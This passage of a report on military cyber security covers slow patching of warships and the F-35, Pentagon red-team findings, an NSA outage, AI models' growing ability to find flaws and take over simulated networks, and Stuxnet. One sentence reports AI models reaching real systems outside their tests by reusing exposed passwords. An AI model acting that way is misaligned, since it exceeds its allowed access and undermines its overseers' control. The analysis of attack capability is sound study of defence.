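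The wait for the ship is the least predictable step. If the ship sails on the day the tester reports the flaw, it will be home long before a slow patch is ready, and the deployment adds no delay. The deployment adds the full 30 weeks only if the patch is ready just after the ship sails. If the Navy judges the flaw serious enough, it might send technicians to the ship or let the crew install the patch during a port visit.

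If the class has twelve ships and one team can install the patch on one ship every two weeks, the last ship gets it at least 22 weeks after the first, even if all twelve are in port. In the meantime, the Navy can protect the unpatched ships with a compensating measure, such as disconnecting the engine controls from the rest of the ship's network.

### Different versions, missing makers and missing chips

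Ships of one class are rarely identical. Later ships may have newer computers than earlier ones, and only some of the older ships will have had an upgrade. If a class of twelve ships has three kinds of control computer and two versions of the software, there are up to six combinations to test. A patch may work on some, fail on others, and need rewriting for one whose computer has too little memory.

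The F-35 has this problem on a larger scale. Newer aircraft have a set of computers called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), and older ones have its predecessor, TR-2. By the end of September 2025, the US services had received 812 F-35s, 158 of them with TR-3. The first TR-3 software was meant to do what the TR-2 software already did, but on new hardware, so a flaw in shared code could easily exist in both. Yet each set of computers has its own series of software versions. DOT&E concluded in its 2024 assessment that the programme could not repair the older series while developing the newer one.

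Older versions can suffer most in this competition. The programme has converted most of its development test aircraft to TR-3, which leaves fewer for testing software for the several hundred fighters that still have TR-2. This is a reasonable choice for finishing the new product, but it is less good for security because the forces would take the old version to war. DOT&E noted in the 2025 assessment that the services had not yet received any combat-capable TR-3 aircraft.

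Variety also slows changes to networks. Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander, told a conference in November that the military must automate changes to its network settings to keep pace with AI-enabled attackers, but cannot do so until it makes its networks simpler and more alike. He asked the audience to imagine the effects of automating such a change on the networks they run now (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). When every network differs, nobody can predict those effects with confidence, so people have to make and check each change by hand.

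A flaw is harder to fix when the company that wrote the software has closed or dropped the product. If the Navy has the source code and the tools that turn it into a working program, another company can take over, although its engineers will need time to understand the code. Without the source code, engineers have to work from the machine instructions on the ship's computer. They can sometimes change a few of these to block the flaw, but the work is slow, and it is hard to be sure the change has no side effects.

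When a manufacturer stops making a processor, the military can still patch the software on the ones it has. The discontinued chip becomes a problem when a patch needs more memory or speed than it offers, or when chips fail and spares run out. The military can stockpile the last of the chips or pay for a copy that behaves like the original. Otherwise it needs a new processor, which means rewriting software and repeating tests.

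Replacing a system's computers can go badly even for a wealthy programme whose manufacturer is still in business, as the F-35's TR-3 upgrade did. Lockheed Martin planned to deliver the first aircraft with the new computers in July 2023, but the software did not work properly on them, and the finished jets stood in storage for a year. The services began accepting them in July 2024, only after the programme had switched off some combat functions that older F-35s already had. The owner of an old system with few users may decide that new computers are not worth the trouble, and rely on compensating measures until the system is retired.

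### Three decades of deferred maintenance

Many repairs also wait because nobody has made them a priority. In September 2026, Stanton attributed this to how the military thinks about its networks. It tracks the readiness of tanks, aircraft and ships, but Stanton said that for three decades it had not treated its networks and data the same way and had put off their upkeep. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* that Stanton told cyber operators they could no longer defer patches or upgrades to newly released operating systems.

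Each decision to postpone an upgrade can look sensible at the time, but the postponed work builds up. A network that has missed one version of an operating system needs a modest upgrade, but one that has missed four may need new hardware and new versions of every program it runs. This is probably what happened with the ALIS update, which replaced operating systems and database software together. DOT&E attributed the long roll-out to the upgrade's unusual size.

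Stanton also said that the number of zero-days had risen tenfold, which makes a backlog more dangerous than it used to be. This statement and the one about three decades deserve some caution. Stanton gave no count of overdue patches and no comparison with a well-run company, and a commander who wants money and authority to modernise has a reason to describe the inherited networks as neglected. But an official responsible for defending those networks gains little from exaggerating their weakness to an audience that may include adversaries. The account is best taken as informed testimony that the problem is widespread, though it does not establish how large the problem is.

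### The price of haste

An outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, illustrated the risks of patching in November 2026. NSANet, the internal network that employees use to exchange classified information, began to fail on Tuesday 17 November. The agency told staff to stagger their arrivals at its headquarters, and by evening it had closed the site to most of them. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that the network was working again on Wednesday, but that managers were still staggering arrivals because logging in put the most strain on it. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, counted three days of disruption. On Friday the agency was back to normal "with exceptions".

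Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack and blamed the outage on patches for PHP, a common programming language. He said some systems had not come back up as expected after the patching. The NSA's statement mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which does not sound like an emergency. *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) quotes Clayton's broader explanation that many organisations were patching outdated systems at about the same time. It also quotes Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who said AI was finding vulnerabilities so fast that agencies felt pressure to patch them "immediately, often all at once".

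There is therefore fairly strong evidence that patching caused the outage, and haste probably contributed, though this is not proven. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* also cites several sources who traced the outage to the PHP patches. Nobody has said publicly how long the NSA tested them, or whether more testing would have caught the fault. A source told Matishak that it was not known whether AI or a person had found the flaw.

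The damage seems to have been limited. The NSA said that its critical functions kept running, and two people familiar with the matter told Matishak that intelligence operations at its site in Georgia did not suffer. Closing a serious vulnerability in a classified network may well be worth three days of disruption. An intruder could have stayed for months and acted at the worst moment, whereas the NSA knew what it had changed and could start restoring it.

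A faulty patch would do more harm on a warship than on NSANet, which is closer to an office network than to a weapon. The NSA could send people home while its engineers worked on the network. If a patched engine controller failed to restart at sea, the ship could lose propulsion, and the engineers who understood the software might be thousands of miles away. The Navy therefore has good reason to test such a patch for longer than the NSA would test one for its office software, but that risk is no reason to let a finished patch wait months for a signature.

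## What security tests of weapon systems have found

The Pentagon has teams that attack its own weapons to find security flaws, often in two rounds. They first search for flaws alongside the people who run the programme, in a cooperative assessment, and then play the enemy while the crew tries to carry out its mission, in an adversarial assessment. The Marine Corps held a cooperative assessment of a new version of its Amphibious Combat Vehicle in June 2024 and an adversarial one in May 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives these dates and calls the testing adequate, but the results are in a classified report. The same is true for several other weapons, so outsiders have to rely on summaries and on one unusually frank audit.

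### What test teams achieved between 2012 and 2017

For its 2018 review, GAO read test reports on selected weapons, most of them late in development. It concluded that nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational tests in the years reviewed had security flaws serious enough to endanger a mission.

The testers seldom needed advanced tools. In one case, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software with default passwords that nobody had changed, so the testers looked them up on the internet.

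How far a test team got into a system depended partly on the access it started with. One weapon kept out remote outsiders but not insiders or visitors with physical access. Another gave ordinary users fewer rights than administrators but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

Once inside a system, one test team watched the operators' screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another put up a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. A simple scan, which most attackers would run first, shut down parts of some systems. One test had to stop for safety reasons after a scan.

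Operators often failed to notice the test attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made its activity as obvious as it could. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. In one test, the operators knew about the attack but still needed outside help to restore the system.

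The reports also contain direct evidence that programmes were slow to fix known flaws. One programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and testers used the same flaws to take control of the system again. Officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed the contractor. In a second case, testers exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had reported. Two cases are too few to estimate how common such delays are.

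Many of these weaknesses had little to do with old hardware. A military could remove some of the easiest ways for attackers to get in, such as default passwords, without replacing equipment. Programmes could also fix flaws before the weapons reached the forces, but GAO did not report how many did.

In 2014 the Pentagon began requiring operational tests to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats, and in 2017 it made cyber security a requirement for every acquisition programme at every stage. GAO noted that tests from 2012 to 2017 would generally reflect the older practices. The full effect of the new ones will take a long time to see, because a weapon that started development in 2017 and took the average of twelve years would reach the forces in 2029.

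Contracts seem to have lagged behind the rules. Most of the programmes in the 2021 GAO review that Carroll cites had signed vague contracts. Under such a contract, a manufacturer could deliver everything it had promised and the system could still fail a security test, leaving the programme to pay to fix it.

### Whether the tests were fair

Some programme officials told GAO that the results were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. This objection has some merit, because a team that starts with a user account and the design documents has not shown that an outsider could break in from abroad. So the "one hour" in the most quoted example is not an estimate of how long a foreign attacker would need.

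Test organisations and the NSA replied that real attackers do not face the testers' limits on time and money. A hostile state can spend months or years studying a weapon, so giving testers the design saves them the time a state would spend obtaining it by spying. This argument holds up well for well-funded attackers but is weaker for others. Because testers are given the design, the tests are better evidence of what an attacker could do after getting in than of how hard it is to get in.

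In other ways the tests probably made the weapons look safer than they were. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers in a hurry look for the easiest way in and leave other flaws undiscovered. The testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and they generally did not attack industrial control systems, such as the computers that run a ship's engines. One weapon used its manufacturer's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to test. Several other tests limited or simulated connections to outside systems.

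The tested weapons were also not a random sample. Some programmes had not been tested because they were too early in development, and others because officials feared a test would disrupt operations. A third group had entered service before the Pentagon put much emphasis on this kind of testing. That group includes the legacy systems that are the main worry when replacement is slow. GAO warned against assuming that untested systems are either more or less secure.

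Officials of some untested programmes were still confident that their weapons were secure. One agency had no test results to show and instead listed the protections it had installed. Such a list is poor evidence of security, because testers routinely got past protections that were installed but worked badly. Other officials told GAO that trying to break into a system is a better way to judge its security than reviewing paperwork.

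The tests are strong evidence that weapons contained exploitable flaws. But even a fair and successful test does not show that the same attack would matter in a war, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a first mover could disable a rival's forces.

### Newer results from the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E's yearly reports are less vivid than the 2018 audit but more recent. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the office assessed whether 12 systems were "survivable", meaning able to withstand the threats they would face in combat. It judged six survivable, two only partly so, and four not survivable. Over the previous nine years, it had judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent.

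The rise to 50 percent is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If the true pass rate were still 30 percent, at least six of twelve systems would pass about one time in eight. The measure also covers threats other than hacking, such as missiles and jamming. But the office attributed the six failures and partial failures of 2025 mainly to cyber weaknesses, so these were still a common problem in new equipment.

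The same office runs a Cyber Assessment Program, which sends red teams (hackers playing the enemy) against military networks, often during large exercises. The program supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025, and the office reported that red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, or the red teams may have fallen behind. The office also said that the teams needed more resources.

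Earlier reports give some reason to take the second explanation seriously. In one, DOT&E also described red teams having more difficulty, but estimated that defences were not improving faster than attackers. DOT&E's fiscal 2019 *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between the red teams' abilities and those of hostile states. If that gap has kept growing, a network can become easier for China or Russia to enter even as testers find it harder.

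Some of the later tests found ways in that an air gap would not block. DOT&E reported that fairly simple radio attacks critically disrupted missions in fiscal 2023. In fiscal 2025, the programme tested the physical security of military sites in nine missions, and at several sites the teams found weaknesses that gave access to the computers. DOT&E also wrote in its fiscal 2022 report that years of assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the networks.

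An exercise can show that a red team got into a system without showing how badly the mission would have gone in a real attack. Commanders need exercises to train their forces and do not want a red team to ruin the training, so in 2025 they still allowed only controlled, low-impact effects.

There were also improvements. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, which the office credited to an onboard defence team and responses prepared in advance. This progress required no new ships. The office also assessed the Joint Fires Network, a priority command system for US forces in the Pacific, six times during its development, so the developers could fix problems early.

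The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The limitations it listed include some networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test. A year earlier, the office had complained that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for several new kinds of threat, including cyber attacks (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*).

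### How many programmes test on time

Pentagon guidance recommends that programmes complete cyber assessments before certain decisions, so they can fix flaws while the design is still easy to change. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO found that fewer major programmes were doing so than the year before. Among large programmes on the rapid pathway, only four of 19 (21%) had completed the assessments or planned to do so before moving to another pathway, compared with three of 12 (25%) the year before.

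The share on the rapid pathway fell from 25 to 21 percent, but one more programme would have made it a small rise. The low level is more informative than the change. Several programmes planned to test later than the guidance recommended. Testing late is much better than not testing, but it may reveal a flaw only after production has begun.

More programmes than the year before told GAO that they used zero-trust principles, but most were not carrying out a zero-trust strategy. Some said they had started before the requirement existed, and others said their weapon had no network connection. Having no connection may be a fair reason not to adopt zero trust, which is mainly about access to networks and their services, but it would be a bad reason to skip security tests altogether. The Pentagon is also partly responsible for the gap, because it wants all its IT organisations to adopt zero trust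 by 2027 but had not yet written separate guidance for weapons when GAO reported.

These figures show whether programmes followed procedures, not how many flaws their weapons have. A weapon may be secure even if it was tested late, and a programme may carry out an approved strategy badly. But when assessments are missed, officials make decisions about a weapon without knowing how well it would withstand a cyber attack.

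In May 2025, David McKeown, a senior Pentagon cyber official, told Breaking Defense that service members, too, did not yet fully understand where their weapons were vulnerable. The department was working on "scorecards" to show regional and other joint commands how well protected their weapons were. A commander who knows that a radar is easy to disrupt can plan for its loss, even if the repair is years away.

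### The 2025 cuts and what the public can still see

DOT&E approves the test plans, watches the tests and reports the results to Congress, but it does not carry out most of the tests itself. It works independently of the officials who are trying to get a weapon into service. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and to drop functions that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere.

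GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The Cyber Assessment Program went from ten posts to five and then up to nine, so it recovered better than most of the office. But it also relies on staff elsewhere in the office who follow ships or aircraft, including the cyber tests of those weapons.

The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, though POGO, a private watchdog group, gives somewhat different figures. Some removals did not reduce scrutiny. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), some programmes had merged or ended, and the office decided it no longer needed to watch others.

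GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing, and staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes each. The shortage of staff has affected at least one cyber security test. In August 2025, DOT&E had too few staff to observe another Pentagon organisation's test of the security of the department's cloud-based office software. The test still took place and DOT&E planned to review the report, but it could not see for itself how hard the testers had tried.

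Weapons on the rapid pathway may be the most exposed to this loss. In fiscal 2024, the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO has since asked whether Congress needs to require that oversight explicitly. Only four of 19 programmes on this pathway planned to complete their cyber assessments on time, so an outside check would be especially useful.

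The Pentagon has given GAO little reply beyond technical comments, though the test office is analysing its workload and staffing. The office's acting head, Carroll Quade, wrote in the annual report that it had kept its objectivity and independence, and that closer cooperation with other testers would remove duplicated effort. Some of the lost work could have been duplicated effort. But members of Congress complained in an August 2026 letter that the department had still given them no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Two former senior Pentagon officials, Frank Kendall and William LaPlante, also defended the office in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Both had worked on the side that buys the weapons, so they had little reason to flatter the test office. LaPlante said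 people had seen it as "a truth-teller".

The public record has also become harder to use. On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". POGO argued that the removal appeared to break laws requiring the department to publish such reports, and posted copies. It also found that in mid-August anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the Pentagon's site. Foreign intelligence services have had years to download the reports, so hiding the links protects very little. Withholding future reports would keep some new information from attackers, but it would also make it much harder for Congress and the public to tell whether the weapons were getting more secure.

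## What AI changes for an attacker facing old military systems

The testers who broke into US weapons between 2012 and 2017 often got in with guessed or default passwords. Once the owner has closed such easy routes, an attacker needs people who can read unfamiliar code, find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. Such people are scarce, so even a large state has to choose which targets they work on. AI models can now do much of this work within hours, sometimes for less than $100. They have improved much less at staying hidden, and they still need a path to the target.

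### Finding flaws and writing exploits

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that was unusually good at hacking. To test it, Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program and its source code in an environment without internet access and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, picked out possible flaws, and ran the program to check them. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

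This search found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which lets a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic. According to Carlini and colleagues, a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, that years of automated testing had missed. Experts had examined both programs closely, and a military program that few outsiders have seen is unlikely to have fewer flaws. Decades of service without a known flaw are therefore weak evidence that it has none.

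The attacker also needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. An earlier Anthropic model wrote a working exploit for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning. But in software that keeps a cloud service's customers apart from one another, the model found a flaw and could not build a working exploit.

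OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in September, becoming the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model earns this rating if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser (one with extra protections) and combined them so that opening a file let the attacker run commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attaches a condition to the rating, "with the right tools and access", which matters a good deal for military targets.

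The security company Irregular tested the same model on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model found zero-days in a widely used database and an up-to-date mobile device. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

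The apparent disagreement between OpenAI and Irregular about hardened targets may only reflect different definitions of "hardened". Irregular's browser exploit worked with one of the browser's main protections switched off, whereas OpenAI reported an attack that got past that kind of protection. Neither result shows how often such attacks would succeed against weapons. Some weapons have had less protection than a modern browser, as the default passwords showed, but they are much harder to obtain and experiment on.

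### Attacks on whole networks

An attacker who wants to stop a warship's engines may have to get through several computers before reaching the engine controls. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on this kind of attack using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked. AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on short expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to fully take over "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

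A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, which is closer to a ship's engine room. Mythos Preview failed there in April, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial ones. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version solved the range the following month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, covered in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, came close to the April version of Mythos Preview.

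AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy". Its designers reviewed the network's security, strengthened its controls and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker, so a model had to find one they had overlooked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had found one.

| Range | Model | Attempts that solved it |
|---|---|---|
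| The Last Ones (weakly defended company network) | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better-protected company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
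| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. A mistake in the set-up also gave the model a head start.

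OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse for the test, so a member of the public could not expect the same results. This offers a military little reassurance, because a government with its own model, or a stolen one, could leave such safeguards out. A more important limitation is the lack of defenders, since no security team was watching Zero Energy and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms on the earlier ranges.

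In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at finding and using flaws but barely better at evading detection, which it managed 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent. An intruder who wants to stop a ship's engines on the first day of a war may have to stay hidden for months. How much skill that takes depends on the defender. In the Pentagon's older tests, some weapon operators failed to notice even a deliberately obvious attack.

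Attempts have also become cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI figures of about $85 for one long attempt on a cyber range with a leading model of early 2026, and $1.19 with a cheap but less capable Chinese model. Either sum is negligible for a state, but AI lets it pursue more targets, since it no longer has to keep its few experts for the most valuable ones.

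### The government systems that Mythos examined

In June 2026 it emerged that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the AI model Mythos on sensitive government systems. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws. Senator Mark Warner said Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not just within weeks, but within hours". *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (IANS, 2026) reports more cautiously that the model identified flaws within hours but may have needed longer to exploit them.

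The two accounts differ greatly, because a list of flaws shows the owner what to repair, whereas a break-in means an attacker with the same access could have read or changed the data. The public does not know which systems the agencies included, whether any belonged to weapons, or how much access the model had at the start. The exercise is good evidence that classified systems contain flaws AI can find quickly, but poor evidence that a foreign power could have done the same from outside.

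Security specialists also disagree about how much help the model needed. Adrian Sanabria, one of the experts IANS consulted, said that all the evidence since the model's release suggested an expert had to direct it before it found anything significant. But Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found nearly all of its zero-days "without any human steering". Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as help. Anthropic's experts did not guide the model during a search, but they chose the programs, built the set-up and paid contractors to check the results. Those contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of the 198 reports they reviewed, so its judgement was good but still needed human checking.

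The models that solved Zero Energy did so without human help, so the need for guidance has probably shrunk since June. That need also protects a military less than it protects a small company, because hostile states already employ experts who can provide the guidance. One expert directing a hundred copies of a model can examine far more code than one working alone.

### Minor flaws in combination, and ten times as many zero-days

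Stanton warns that AI lets attackers chain minor flaws. Suppose one flaw in a ship's network shows any user a list of account names, a second lets a user reset certain accounts, and a third lets one of those accounts send commands to the engine controls. Each might get a low severity rating because none stops the engines alone, but an attacker could stop them by combining all three.

People have long chained flaws together, but finding combinations that work is laborious. A system with 100 minor flaws has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, nearly all of them useless. A model can work through far more of these than a person would have patience for. The OpenBSD crash combined two mistakes, the first of which is normally harmless, and one of Mythos Preview's browser exploits used four flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026)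 names this ability to assemble complete attacks as part of what concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests.

Chaining also gives the defender an opportunity, because fixing any one flaw in a chain breaks that chain. If the Navy knew which minor flaw appeared in the most chains, it could fix that one first. But it would have to search for the chains itself, and the attacker might find another route.

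Stanton also spoke of a tenfold rise in zero-days, but Lawrence's report of the speech gives no period or source for the figure. It presumably refers to discoveries, since undiscovered flaws can't be counted. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of all kinds have only about doubled, though there has been a surge in some kinds of software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the maintainers of Linux, an operating system on which much of the internet runs, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month. "Tenfold" is best read as a senior official's description of a steep rise, not a measurement.

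Most of the newly discovered flaws were in the software all along, so the rise in discoveries does not mean that software has become worse. Each flaw that a friendly researcher finds and the owner repairs is one fewer for an enemy to use. The danger comes from the wait for repairs, which is long for a warship, and from flaws that a hostile state finds and keeps secret.

So far, attackers do not seem to have used many of the new flaws. In late November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". This is less reassuring about states than about criminals, because a government with a zero-day that works on an enemy's radar has good reason to save it for a war.

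### Old and custom code

Obscurity used to give old military software some protection. Such software may be written in a language few people still learn and run on a processor nobody makes any more. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the code of a 1980s radar would have needed specialists to spend months understanding it, when they could have been working on more widely used software.

AI has weakened this protection, though it is hard to say by how much. Models can read many programming languages and analyse programs without the source code. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found Irregular's mobile-device flaw by taking apart the device's own software. IANS concluded from the June disclosure that AI speeds up the search for flaws in old and custom-built systems in particular. Most of the published successes, however, are on browsers, operating systems and office networks, which are well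 covered in models' training data. Models may do worse on a rare processor with a secret manual. Owners of legacy systems would be unwise to rely on this, because they cannot easily change those systems if the next model does better.

### Reaching an isolated system

An attacker who has found a flaw in the warship's engine controls still has to reach them. Jake Williams, another of IANS's experts, thought the alarm about classified networks was overdone because "you first have to get on the network to exploit anything". The published tests give little reason to disagree, since AISI described its earlier ranges as starting after the attacker has gained access to the network.

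Isolation also removes the feedback that the models relied on in these tests. On a range, a model tries a step, sees the result and adjusts, perhaps thousands of times. If a ship's engine controls have no outside connection, no results come back. The strongest models run in data centres and would not fit on the ship's control computer, so the attacker would have to send in a much smaller program with the whole plan worked out beforehand. AI could help to write that program, but success on a range does not measure how well it would work.

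Those who are more alarmed reply that few military systems are perfectly isolated. Updates, spare parts and maintenance laptops come from contractors, whose office networks are much more like the targets that models now handle well. A model could break into a contractor's network and hide malicious code in an update, which technicians would then carry into the isolated system. Isolation can also fail through carelessness. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four leading AI companies reached real systems outside the tests during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

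AI therefore makes the indirect routes easier but does little for routes that need a person on site. An attacker still needs someone to join a ship tour or plug in a USB device, for example, though Pentagon testers found in 2025 that people could physically reach the computers at several military sites. For a well-isolated system, gaining access is probably still the hardest part of the attack.

### Obtaining a copy to study

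Anthropic's method of finding flaws depended on having the program. The model could run it as many times as needed, and a crash showed at once that a guess was right. An attacker who has never seen the engine-control software can't test guesses this way. The model could still look for flaws in standard components that the ship might contain, but it would have to guess which components and versions those were.

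This kind of secrecy tends to weaken as a system ages. Over several decades, a weapon's design passes through many contractors and maintenance depots and sometimes to foreign buyers, and an enemy may capture a working example in battle. An old system's design has therefore had more chances to leak than a new one's. AI helps an attacker break into a supplier's network and sort through the documents found there, a job that once required a large staff if a spy stole a million pages.

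A stolen copy of the software may be of limited use without its hardware. An engine controller is built to receive signals from real pumps and sensors, and may not start without them. The attacker can build a simulation, probably with AI's help, but a flaw that works in the simulation may not work on the ship. The copy also may not include current passwords and encryption keys. Even so, AI seems to ease this limit more than the other two. Once a state has a good copy, it can search for flaws for years without touching the target or alerting anyone.

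### Confidence that the attack will work

A commander who plans an air raid around a cyber attack on the enemy's radars needs to know that the radars will fail at the planned time. The attacker cannot rehearse on the real radars without risking discovery. A new software version or a replaced component may have removed the flaw the attack relies on, and the crew may have a backup the attacker does not know about. An AI model that takes over a test network in three attempts out of ten can try again after a failure, but a failed attack on a real radar may warn the defender.

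Suppose the raid needs 20 radars to fail, and the attack has a 90 percent chance of working on each, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 fail is 12 percent. If the attacker can also use a second method that is equally good and fails for unrelated reasons, the chance that any given radar fails rises to 99 percent, and the chance that all 20 fail rises to 82 percent. Finding a second method used to take scarce experts months, so finding flaws faster and with fewer experts could make a real difference.

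The figures are assumptions, and the assumption of independence is the most doubtful. If all the radars run the same software, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest, and one update could defeat it everywhere. Differences between units make a military slower to patch, but they also make it harder for an attacker to disable everything at once. Slow repair, by contrast, clearly helps the attacker, because an exploit for software that has not changed in five years will probably still work next year, while one for software that changes every month may stop working before anyone uses it.

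AI can improve the attacker's simulations and supply more backup methods, but it cannot reveal what the defender has kept secret or changed since the attacker last looked. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest when the attack has to disable nearly everything at a chosen moment.

Small Wars Journal's *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (2026) is one of the more pessimistic military assessments of the new models. In it, Travis Veillon, a former Marine who works for the US Army Corps of Engineers, predicts that enemies will have lasting access to military networks, rather than that they will land a decisive cyber strike. He expects fuel to go to the wrong place, messages to arrive late and units to stop trusting their screens. The essay is a forecast and offers no case in which AI has done this to an army. But such a campaign would suit the models, which are best at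 breaking into many ordinary networks cheaply, and it could succeed even if a large share of the individual attacks failed.

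## What cyber attacks on armed forces have achieved so far

States have attacked each other's military and nuclear computers for about twenty years, so fears of AI-enabled attack can be checked against what earlier attacks did. The public evidence is patchy because attackers hide their methods, victims hide their losses, and some recent accounts come from officials with a reason to boast. Some attacks stopped equipment from working, and these can be judged by how long the disruption lasted and whether it changed the fighting. In other cases, intruders only stole data or kept their access for later, which may matter a great deal in a future war but has not yet disabled anything.

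### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the standard example of a cyber attack that breaks machinery. It attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Natanz was a nuclear fuel plant, not a military unit, but its control computers were more like the operational technology in a ship's engine room than an office network.

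Stuxnet took years to prepare. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis of the oldest known version, dates the start of development to November 2005 at the latest and the software's first appearance to November 2007. That version was designed to damage the centrifuges by closing valves. The best-known damage came about four years after development began. Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than ordinary breakdowns would explain, and Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) judged in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that Stuxnet could be the reason.

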